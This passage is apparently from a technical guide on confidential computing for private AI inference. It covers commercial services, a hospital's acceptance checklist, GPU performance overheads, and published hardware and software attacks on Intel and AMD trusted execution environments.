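Retired loaders are dangerous for a similar reason. If the key policy still lists a version with a known flaw, an attacker who controls the host can start the old image, exploit the flaw and read the weights from inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Retired versions therefore need to be removed from the key policy, as well as from the hospital's own list of accepted measurements.

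Logs often leak user data by accident during repairs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. If it decrypts the traffic, it may record thousands of users' requests in full while engineers are looking for a fault. Caches and databases can also expose data. Many services store processed prompts to avoid processing a long document twice, or fetch records from a database to add to the prompt. Any data that leaves the TEE for a cache or database has to be encrypted under a key that stays inside the TEE.

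Third-party software is hard to avoid, since the loader needs an operating system, a machine-learning library and much else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader requires. The computer that builds the image needs the same care. They cite a 2016 conference talk showing that the vendor's website served tools for building SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection, so anyone who controlled the network could have replaced the tools.

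### Services in use in 2026

Several large companies run private inference services for consumers, and the big cloud providers rent out the components for building one. These offerings differ most in how much an outsider can check.

| Service | Promise | What outsiders can inspect | What outside checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Nobody except the user can read a request, and nothing remains after the reply | Software images, a transparency log, some source code and a simulated server | Loose checks on access tokens; a flaw that could leak data, since fixed |
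| Google Private AI Compute | The same privacy as processing on the phone | At launch, a technical brief and an auditor's report | A timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses |
| Meta Private Processing | AI features in WhatsApp without Meta reading the messages | A published specification | A relay attack on the connection |
| Confidential GPUs rented from a cloud | Isolation from the cloud's software and staff | Attestation reports, and whatever the customer builds | Depends on the customer's service |

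Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), launched in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so an engineer dealing with an outage can see only a fixed set of measurements. Each server also generates new random storage keys when it restarts, which makes anything left on its disk unreadable.

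PCC also tries to stop an attacker from targeting a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address. The device proves it is authorised with a single-use token, which Apple signs without being able to recognise it later. The device also encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. An attacker who had broken into one server would therefore get a small, random share of the traffic and couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to that server. The reference design has no comparable protection, though a hospital needs it less because the provider already knows who its customer is.

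Outsiders can examine PCC unusually closely. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run the server software on a researcher's Mac, source code for some security-critical parts, and rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws. But Apple can wait up to 90 days after adding a release to its transparency log to publish the software image. During that time, devices may trust a release that outside researchers cannot yet inspect.

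PCC's formal audits are narrower. According to Apple's page on them, the quarterly reports cover how the company installs, checks and protects its servers, and the auditor expresses no opinion on the AI services.

Independent researchers have looked at the requests themselves. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Apple's devices and altered the tokens it sends. The devices did follow the published protocol, and the replies didn't depend on earlier requests, as one would expect if PCC keeps nothing. The servers were less strict than Apple's documents suggest:

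- They accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times.
- They accepted a token from one Mac together with a longer-lived credential from another, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the two belong together.
- They ignored the signature on the longer-lived credential. Apple's published source code contains that check, but it did not seem to be active.

None of this exposed a prompt, but it matters because the running service differed from the published code. Researchers can't rule out other differences by rebuilding the software, because Apple's builds are not reproducible. Dittmar and colleagues also found that each token contains a value that could link several requests to the same device. Apple limits that risk by giving the necessary data only to the server that processes the request.

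A more serious flaw became public in May 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records that an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to make a PCC server leak sensitive information. Apple has fixed the flaw. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the leak involved information about requests, such as their length, and attestation would have missed the change to a settings file because it didn't cover that file. The researcher tested this only in Apple's simulated environment, but the flaw still shows why a hospital should ask which settings a measurement includes.

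In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several precautions beyond the TEE:

- Apple counts the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and includes it in the promise to publish all binaries.
- A public-style ledger, which nobody can secretly edit, lists every Google machine in the service.
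- Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation relies on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. One stolen signing key would then not be enough to fake a server.
- A separate confidential virtual machine, which takes no input from outside, holds the keys for decrypting requests.

Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the two companies developed open-source host software for the purpose. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Researchers need that guide to examine the Google version as closely as the original.

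Google's consumer system, Private AI Compute, opened in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to support Pixel phone features such as summaries of voice recordings. The Hacker News (2025) lists protections that resemble Apple's, including encrypted memory, no remote login on the TPU machines, anonymous tokens, and relays run by other companies. The main difference from Apple's system at launch was what outsiders could verify. In its technical brief, Google cites an external auditor's approval of the design and promises better ways to check the system independently over time.

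That auditor was the security company NCC Group, whose *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the whole architecture followed by a closer look at selected components. The Hacker News reports that the auditors found a timing leak in the relay that could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because the traffic of many simultaneous users makes the signal hard to read. NCC Group (2025) also notes that its coverage of several components was limited, including crash files and the attestation between the front-end servers and the model. The audit is therefore weaker evidence for the security of these components, where builders commonly make mistakes, than for the security of the design as a whole.

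WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta can't run an ordinary AI service on them. Meta instead built Private Processing, which handles AI requests in TEEs. The connection protocol for Private Processing has the relay flaw described earlier, which an audit by Trail of Bits missed.

A model owner that wants to build its own service can rent confidential virtual machines. Microsoft's Azure offers them with H100 GPUs. In 2026, Google Cloud introduced a cheaper type with RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. It was in preview when InfoQ reported on it in July. The security company DigiCert provides attestation for Google's customers, so they don't have to rely on Google to vouch for its own machines.

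Amazon instead uses its Nitro System, which combines its own hardware and hypervisor and gives staff no way to log in to customers' machines. Its service terms guarantee this, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outside company has verified the claim. But Amazon also controls the key that signs the attestation, so a customer whose threat model includes Amazon gets more protection from a TEE whose root of trust belongs to another company.

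These offerings all supply only an isolated machine. The customer still has to build the loader, the key policy and the encrypted route for prompts, and could make any of the mistakes in the table above. InfoQ (2025) points developers to OpenPCC, an open-source framework for private inference, which at least gives them code to start from.

### An acceptance checklist for the data owner

The hospital should get evidence on each of the following points before it sends a real record. It should refuse any service that fails one of the first six.

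1. The hospital's software encrypts each prompt with a key tied to the attestation report. No load balancer, reseller or other machine outside the TEE can decrypt it.
2. The hospital, or a verifier it has chosen, checks the attestation. In a test, its software refuses a server with an unknown measurement, a processor in debug mode and a GPU with confidential mode off.
3. When a check fails, the request fails too. The service never falls back on an unprotected server to stay available.
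4. The hospital or an auditor it trusts has connected the measurement to source code, and the provider announces new versions early enough for someone to review them.
5. The attestation evidence covers settings that the program loads after launch, at least those for logging, debugging and network access.
6. Nobody at the provider or the model owner can open a session inside the TEE, even during an outage.
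7. The provider supplies a list of every log entry, metric and crash file that leaves the TEE. The hospital sends test prompts with unique phrases, and the provider lets it search the logs for them.
8. A second list gives every network address that the loader may contact, with a reason for each.
9. If a KMS holds a key to the hospital's records, the hospital controls the policy. Two people have to approve each change, and the hospital can see every use of the key.
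10. After a security fix, the provider removes the old version from its key policies by a fixed deadline and tells customers which measurement to stop accepting.
11. Each audit report names the software version, the components examined, the methods used and the findings that remain open. The hospital compares this with the points above, because an audit of how servers are installed is no evidence about logging.
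12. The contract sets a deadline for reporting an intrusion, including one that the provider believes the TEE contained.

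## What the protection costs in speed

On current Nvidia GPUs, a well-tuned confidential AI service usually loses between 1 and 8 percent of its throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second. With untuned software, the same hardware can lose more than a third. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed in both cases. The delay comes from sending commands and data through the encrypted channels around the GPU, so the loss depends mainly on how often the software uses those channels.

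### Eight B200s with the protection on and off

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid published the most detailed measurements so far, from a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. They ran each workload on the same machine with the same disks, once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on and once with both off. They restarted the server between runs because leftovers from an earlier test can slow a confidential GPU. One early run without these precautions showed a 16 percent loss on a workload that actually loses 2 percent.

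Both researchers work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential inference and benefits if the measured slowdown is small. But their study reports bad results as well as good ones, and it traces the slowdown to two causes.

One source of slowdown is a fixed delay for each command. A GPU waits for commands from the processor, for example to multiply two matrices. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. The added delay is the same however much work the command starts, so it matters less when the GPU handles a large batch of requests together.

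Software can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of commands that the GPU replays when given a single instruction. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model and sends about 181 commands per step. Confidential mode lengthened each step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds when the program sent the commands one by one, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when it used a graph. The slowdown without a graph is about 20 microseconds per command. With all eight GPUs in one protected group, the delay was about 31 microseconds. The 12-microsecond figure is therefore a minimum, as stated in the study.

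The other slowdown comes from encrypting the intermediate results that GPUs exchange when they share a model. Encryption cut the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18 percent and raised the time for a very short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The study reports a 10 percent loss of speed for two common group exchanges, but the speeds it lists work out to losses of 16 and 13 percent. A larger batch does not make this slowdown proportionally smaller, because it also produces more traffic.

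Encryption may not explain all of the delay between GPUs. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, even though Hopper does not encrypt this traffic. Verma and Drean suspect that a set-up step in Nvidia's closed firmware contributes to the delay.

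### A worked example

Asad and Grunseid tested the command overhead on a real service. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-weight model, on one B200 using vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. The batch size was 8, so each step produced eight tokens. Confidential mode reduced throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

- Ordinary step: 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 milliseconds
- Confidential step: 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 milliseconds
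- Difference: 2.28 milliseconds
- Commands that would explain it: 2.28 milliseconds ÷ 12 microseconds = 190

vLLM sends about 185 commands per step in this set-up, because it splits its graph at every attention layer. The study calls the match exact. It is actually about 3 percent off, which is still close.

The same slowdown looks smaller when reported as lost throughput than as added time. If a step takes 50 percent longer, its throughput falls by 33 percent. A buyer comparing two studies therefore needs to know which measure each one uses.

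The close match does not prove that commands cause the delay. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) attribute the delay to small copies from the processor to the GPU instead. They work for Phala, another seller of confidential inference. They tested vLLM on a B300, a faster Blackwell GPU, and found six such copies per step, each adding an estimated fixed delay of about 330 microseconds. Six copies would add about 2 milliseconds, so this explanation fits the example above almost as well. In their test, these copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

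Other evidence supports the view that submitting commands adds overhead. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the slowdown. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* also identifies command submission as often the larger factor. Both sources of overhead probably matter, in proportions that vary with the software version and the workload. Software can reduce both in a similar way, by crossing the boundary less often and doing more each time.

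### Why the loss ranges from under 1 to 39 percent

The table gives Asad and Grunseid's main results. The training rows show extra time per step, and the others show lost throughput.

| Workload | Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% | Few delays left |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% | The GPU waits while the processor collects each token |
| Eight GPUs, tuned, long answers | About 3% | Traffic between GPUs |
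| Four GPUs, same model and answers | 1.5% | Less traffic between GPUs |
| Eight GPUs, tuned, short answers | About 14% | Traffic while reading the prompt |
| Eight-GPU training in bf16 | 10–13% | Traffic between GPUs |
| Eight-GPU training in FP8 | 24% | The same traffic, as a larger share of the step |

After each inference step, the CPU has to copy the new tokens from the GPU. Serving programs usually save time by preparing the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the program, leaving the GPU idle. This delay causes the worst inference result. With 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy only 57 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent in ordinary mode.

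A patch moves the waiting to a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. With this and other fixes, a 72-billion-weight model lost at most 0.6 percent of its speed when prompts had 1,024 tokens and answers had 256. Across ten other combinations of lengths, the median loss was 1.2 percent and the largest was 6.5 percent. A loss under 1 percent is therefore realistic for some workloads on one GPU, but not for all.

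For the multi-GPU tests, Asad and Grunseid used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token (about 6 billion of 229 billion). They split every layer across the GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism, so the GPUs had to exchange and combine their results at each layer. Reading a prompt produces a burst of this traffic, while generating each token adds little. Longer answers spread the initial delay over more tokens, so the slowdown fell from 14.4 percent for 256-token answers to 10.1 percent for 512 and 7.0 percent for 1,024. In repeated runs at 2,048 tokens, it was about 3 percent.

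The hospital's discharge letters are about 400 tokens long, so the hospital should expect a speed loss of 10 to 14 percent on a service like this one, not 3 percent.

Training involves much more traffic between GPUs. For a model with 41 billion weights, protection lengthened a training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds in FP8, an 8-bit format. FP8 usually saves time, but here it was slower than bf16 even without protection.

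### How other measurements compare

Nvidia's own tests used eight-GPU B300 hardware, a model with 397 billion weights and patched software. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, which fits Asad and Grunseid's results for tuned systems. Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length it tested reached that level.

Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which also sells confidential inference. They found about 1 percent extra time per token with tuned software, about 30 percent with unpatched vLLM under heavy load, and more than 100 percent when few requests were running. Their training runs on eight GPUs lost 18 to 32 percent of throughput, more than Asad and Grunseid's. The highest losses came from LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and does less calculation per step, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share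 of each step's time.

Yin and Wang measured speed losses of 1 to 28 percent on one B300. The 1 percent loss came from a test in which requests arrived slowly, so the encrypted channel was often idle. Most of their B300 results come from single runs.

All four Blackwell studies come from companies that sell confidential computing or the chips for it. Their rough agreement on tuned systems is reassuring, since three of them also published large losses for untuned ones, but the low figures still need an independent test. The academic studies used Hopper GPUs:

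- Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4 to 8 percent for a small model on an H100. Intel supported the work.
- Schambach and colleagues measured throughput overheads of 35 to 63 percent for another small model on an H200, a later Hopper GPU. The overhead shrank as batches grew.
- Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, made one H100 switch repeatedly between models. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without protection, mainly because loading each model took longer with it.
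- Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times for the largest version of GPT-2. Sending data in larger pieces cut the latter to 3.03 times.

These results are mainly of historical interest, but they support the basic explanation. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) found in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that most calculations on an H100 ran at normal speed once the data were in GPU memory. Sending commands took up to 5.31 times as long, according to their conference slides.

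Newer hardware does not automatically reduce the loss. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 percent on the faster B300. The B300 finishes its calculations sooner, but its encrypted channel is no faster, so the channel takes up a larger share of the time.

### Startup, attestation and several hosts

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start, how long attestation takes, or how fast several hosts work together. Other studies report some of these measurements.

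Attestation takes little time. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for a processor and GPU together, with the verifier on the same machine, so a real network would add some delay. Nvidia says the check usually happens once, at startup. If the hospital's software repeats it for each session, each session starts about a second later, but individual requests are no slower.

Loading a model can take much longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-weight model with vLLM's standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with one designed for confidential mode. Both loaders ran with the protection on, so the difference shows the benefit of the better loader, not the cost of encryption.

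Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for copying data to a GPU in one test and 3.5 in another, and their paper does not reconcile the two results. At those speeds, copying 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 10 or 29 seconds. Verma and Drean report a range of 4 to 11 gigabytes per second, which does not resolve the difference. Copying speed hardly affects a service that loads one model and keeps it running, but a provider that often switches models should run its own timing tests.

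The evidence on using several hosts together is older. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. TDISP should help, but *CVM-Store* (2026) describes it as not yet widely available commercially.

### Costs other than speed

Without the GPU's performance counters, engineers have fewer ways to find out why a service is slow. They have to reproduce the problem in developer mode, with made-up data on a test machine. On the live service, they can still measure total throughput and profile the software on the CPU.

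The restricted timers can also slow the service itself. Some programs time several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest, so false readings may lead them to choose a slow one.

Fewer machines are suitable, too. A hospital with A100s, which predate Nvidia's confidential mode, would have to replace them or rent newer GPUs. Google Cloud requires a specific machine type for confidential H100s (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*). On B300 servers, Yin and Wang could assign GPUs to a customer only in groups of one, two, four or eight, so a model that needs five GPUs would occupy eight.

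Memory and electricity are minor concerns. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reserved only 700 megabytes of a B200's memory and did not increase power use. A GPU that spent more time waiting used less power.

### Choices that keep the cost low

1. Use serving software adapted to confidential mode. The most important change is collecting tokens in a separate thread, which Nvidia's modified versions of SGLang and TensorRT-LLM do. For unpatched vLLM, Yin and Wang recommend turning off asynchronous scheduling, the feature that overlaps one step with the next. On a B300 this raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. On an H200 it made almost no difference.
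2. Record as much of each step as possible in CUDA graphs.
3. Keep the weights and the key-value cache in GPU memory. When Yin and Wang moved cached prompts back from main memory, the median wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds because of the protection.
4. Split each layer across no more GPUs than the model needs. MiniMax-M2.7 kept 94 percent of its throughput on four GPUs instead of eight, and lost half as much to encryption.
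5. For long prompts, avoid splitting the attention layers if the model allows it. Asad and Grunseid ran one model with whole attention layers on each GPU, and its loss fell from 11 to 2 percent as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Another model, with its attention layers split in two, went from 9 to 14.5 percent.
6. Train in bf16 unless a test shows that FP8 is faster with the protection on.
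7. For a small model with few users, get a price for a processor-only TEE. Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as an Intel processor with TDX when batches were small. The advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128.
8. Test at the busiest load the service will face. Wang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-weight model on an H100 reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and 40 without. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity on a single H100. For short letters on a tuned Blackwell service, 15 percent is a reasonable starting point until the hospital has its own measurements.

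## How the isolation has been broken

Since 2025, researchers have found ways to bypass the protections of all the main server TEEs: Intel's SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP. A hospital judging these attacks should look first at the access each one needs. Some require a person to open the server. Others require only control of the host's software, which a TEE is supposed to withstand. Some timing attacks work from an ordinary customer's account on the same machine.

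### Why encrypted memory still leaks

A server's memory modules plug into sockets outside the processor. Someone who opens the case can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its socket to record or disturb the traffic. Current server processors encrypt that traffic deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text as long as the key stays the same. Intel (2026) describes this method as a codebook in a technical paper on its memory protections.

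Suppose a program writes each patient's test result to the same place in memory in turn, and every result is either positive or negative. An observer who sees the encrypted values 8c41, 8c41, 2f07 and 8c41 can't decrypt them but can tell that the third patient's result differs from the others. If the observer already knows one of the results, they can work out the rest. Secret keys can leak in a similar way, because software often handles a key in small pieces that have few possible values.

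Mixing a fresh number into every write would hide the repetition, but the processor would have to keep track of every number. Intel's early SGX for personal computers had stronger protection. As Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail*, Intel gave it up on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Two attacks in autumn 2025 worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. One of them, WireTap, recorded the encrypted traffic and recovered the key with which an SGX machine signs its attestation reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. Anyone with that key can pass off an ordinary computer as genuine SGX hardware.

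Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50 to redirect memory accesses. The attack worked on SGX and SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025). On SGX, it let the researchers read and change protected memory. KU Leuven (2025), where several of the researchers work, pointed out that data-centre maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

Intel (2025) assigned no CVE (the public identifier for a security flaw) to either attack because it had never promised protection against someone with this kind of access. It recommended an optional "cryptographic integrity" mode on newer processors, which gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD planned no fix for Battering RAM, according to its advisory *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

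In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the recording method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to control the server's operating system.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. AMD's "ciphertext hiding" feature, which stops a hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted memory, did not prevent this because the interposer reads memory without going through the hypervisor.

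*TEE.fail* (2025) lists Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among the platforms studied. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the encryption in existing chips by updating their microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. AMD said it planned no mitigation.

### How unprotected GPU work passed Nvidia's check

Chuang and colleagues also defeated the check on Nvidia's confidential mode without breaking into a GPU. They used the stolen key to forge the processor's attestation report, which described a TDX virtual machine running the approved software, although no such virtual machine existed. They then combined it with a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer.

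The approved software would normally catch this substitution when setting up its encrypted channel to the GPU, but it was not running. Only the forged report indicated that it was. The researchers built a language-model service with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running programs in TDX. They ran it this way, without TEE protection, and it still passed Nvidia's attestation.

The hospital therefore can't treat a valid GPU report as independent evidence when the processor's report may be forged.

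### DDRop

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an interposer that interferes with DDR5 memory instead of only recording it. The parts cost $159 per device, excluding assembly and development. The attacker has to control the host's BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and either its operating system or its hypervisor. Someone also has to install the device in person, which takes minutes. After that, the attacker can do everything through software.

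DDRop makes selected writes to memory disappear. Server TEEs do not guarantee freshness, meaning that the processor can't check whether encrypted data are the latest version. Suppose a program changes a user's access from "allowed" to "blocked". If that write disappears, the processor later reads the old value, "allowed", which still decrypts correctly, so the program gets no sign of an error.

On Intel TDX, the researchers obtained three things:

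- They read the private memory of another customer's virtual machine.
- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original settings. Its attestation status did not change, so a repeated check would not have exposed the attack.
- They gave a virtual machine of their own the measurement of a legitimate program, and the TDX software issued a valid report for it.

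The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the first two results apply only to TDX's default mode. The forged measurement also works in cryptographic integrity mode. A hospital that requires that mode protects its own running virtual machine against these two attacks, but could still send records to an impostor with a forged measurement.

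DDRop also works on SGX and on AMD's SEV-SNP, where it can leave a protected virtual machine working with old data. The forged attestation was demonstrated on TDX. A fix for existing Intel processors looks unlikely, since Intel had stated in its technical paper five months earlier that neither mode protects against physical replay of old data.

### Attacks through the host's software

An attacker who works entirely through software can strike many servers from a distance. Five such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP became public in 2026.

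| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the researchers obtained | AMD server processors | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | Hypervisor | A private key, login without a password, and control of the virtual machine's operating system | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Microcode from July 2025 |
| Fabricked (April) | Host administrator rights and BIOS | Access to private memory; forged attestation | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
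| Staleus (June) | Hypervisor | Full read and write access to an attested virtual machine | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
| Mior (November) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Read and write access; forged attestation | Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly | Firmware in August 2026; platform update planned for December |
| Skyfall (November) | Hypervisor | Processor register contents and a disk-encryption key | EPYC processors | Microcode in August 2026; platform update planned for November |

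AMD sent out the first fixes for StackWarp, Fabricked and Staleus months before the attacks became public, which helps customers who keep up with updates. But AMD delivers platform firmware to server makers, who pass it on to providers, who then have to install it. The hospital therefore needs to know when its own provider installed the fixes.

Sources differ on which processors StackWarp affects. CISPA, the German research centre where several of its discoverers work, lists Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the first two EPYC generations, neither of which supports SEV-SNP, as unaffected. On later generations, a single faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit private key, according to The Hacker News (2026).

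Researchers at ETH Zurich developed three attacks, Fabricked, Staleus and Mior, that target the separate security processor in AMD's chips. This processor sets up the protection, keeps records about each virtual machine and signs attestation reports. It reaches main memory through connections inside the chip, and software under the provider's control can configure parts of those connections. The researchers interfered with them so that the security processor worked from wrong data or its changes never took effect. XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the team's own account, explains that the Staleus attack does not apply to Intel TDX, which has no such co-processor.

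Mior exploits a different flaw from the one AMD fixed after Fabricked. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that it gave access to a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 test attempts. The team also copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software. They did all of this on a single EPYC 9135 processor. The attack needs a graphics card or similar device, which AI servers usually have. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only because it doesn't require tampering with the memory modules.

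AMD's severity ratings understate what these attacks mean for a TEE customer. On the standard scale, which runs to 10, Staleus scored 4.0, Fabricked 5.9, and StackWarp 3.2 or 4.6 depending on the version of the scale. The scale lowers a flaw's score when the attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, but in confidential computing the administrator is the attacker the hospital is paying to keep out. A provider that delays updates for low-scoring flaws could leave these unpatched for months.

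AMD and XCA also disagree about how hard the Staleus attack is to carry out. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* states that the attack depends on precise timing, while XCA reports that it always succeeded and needed no special code in the victim's virtual machine. XCA tested the attack on two processor models, which is stronger evidence than AMD's general description.

Skyfall reads data but does not change it. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, used traces left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. To get the disk-encryption key, they altered the test virtual machine to pause at a convenient moment. This makes the test less realistic than the one for Mior, although they say a real attacker could reach the same point without the change. According to *SKYFALL*, the attack also exposed decrypted microcode and memory reserved for system management.

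Intel's TDX has had less trouble of this kind, but a malicious host can still learn about a virtual machine by watching how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which researchers inferred sensitive data this way. Intel says programs can avoid the leak by not letting secret values determine which memory they access. For a hospital's service, whoever writes the loader and its libraries must do this. AMD takes a similar position in its notes on *TDXRay* and on *SNPeek*, a toolkit for finding such leaks on AMD chips. AMD treats these leaks as outside its threat model, but has added features to Zen 5 that address some of them.

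### What applies to GPUs in confidential mode

Two studies from 2026 show how much one GPU customer can learn about another through timing. Both used ordinary shared machines, so neither demonstrates a leak in Nvidia's confidential mode.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examined the GH200, which combines an Nvidia processor and a Hopper GPU. A provider can divide the GPU into partitions and rent them to different customers. From one partition, a spy without administrator rights could identify the language model running in another with around 90 percent accuracy or more. The spy could also estimate how many tokens the model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. Nvidia told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue because the leaked information was coarse.

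The second attack works across separate GPUs. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one customer's GPU repeatedly timed its own reads from main memory. The reads slowed down when a model on another GPU was writing to that memory. The researchers used the duration of each slowdown to estimate the length of the model's answer, and their estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly. They could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5 percent accuracy, if its refusals were shorter than its answers.

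The method worked from start to finish on about two-thirds of the new model processes tested, and only when the model sent data to main memory continuously. It got no usable signal from a more typical production set-up, where traffic comes in short bursts.

It is unclear how far either result applies to confidential mode. In PAGE404, the customers shared a GPU driver, whereas in confidential mode each customer's virtual machine runs its own. The attack by Song and colleagues relies on a shared memory controller, the circuit that handles access to main memory. A TEE is not designed to hide delays there, so confidential mode may not block the attack. Keeping the weights and the key-value cache in GPU memory, which already makes a confidential service faster, should leave less for such an attacker to measure. In the study, placing customers on separate memory controllers almost removed the signal.

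The attacks on processors matter more for confidential GPUs. An attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory can take the driver's keys and any prompts the driver has not yet encrypted for the GPU. A service that pairs a confidential GPU with a vulnerable AMD processor is therefore exposed to Staleus and Mior, even if the GPU has no flaw.

### One stolen key and many machines

Each processor has its own attestation key, so stealing one does not reveal the others. But one stolen key can still do wider damage, because the hospital's software typically accepts any chip whose certificates lead back to Intel's or AMD's root key. An attacker could buy one server, take it home and extract its key. A dishonest provider that obtained this key could use it to sign false reports for every ordinary computer in its data centre. In each false report, the hospital would see a valid signature, the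 expected measurement and its own fresh nonce.

Keysight (2025) calls this problem "Break Once, Run Everywhere" because a verifier can't tell that a report came from a stolen key. An outside attacker who can divert the hospital's connection could also use the same key.

Breaking into one machine does more damage when machines share secrets. The blockchain network Secret kept the same master key in the SGX enclaves of all its validators, the computers that run the network. Chuang and colleagues broke into one validator's enclave and got the master key, which exposed confidential data across the network. A model owner faces a similar risk because every server that runs the model receives the same data key.

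Revocation limits the damage once someone knows which key is stolen. The chip maker adds that chip's certificate to a public list, and the hospital's software refuses any report that depends on that certificate. The software has to download the list regularly and should stop if it can't get a current copy. Revocation can't protect against a theft nobody has noticed or recover records the hospital has already sent.

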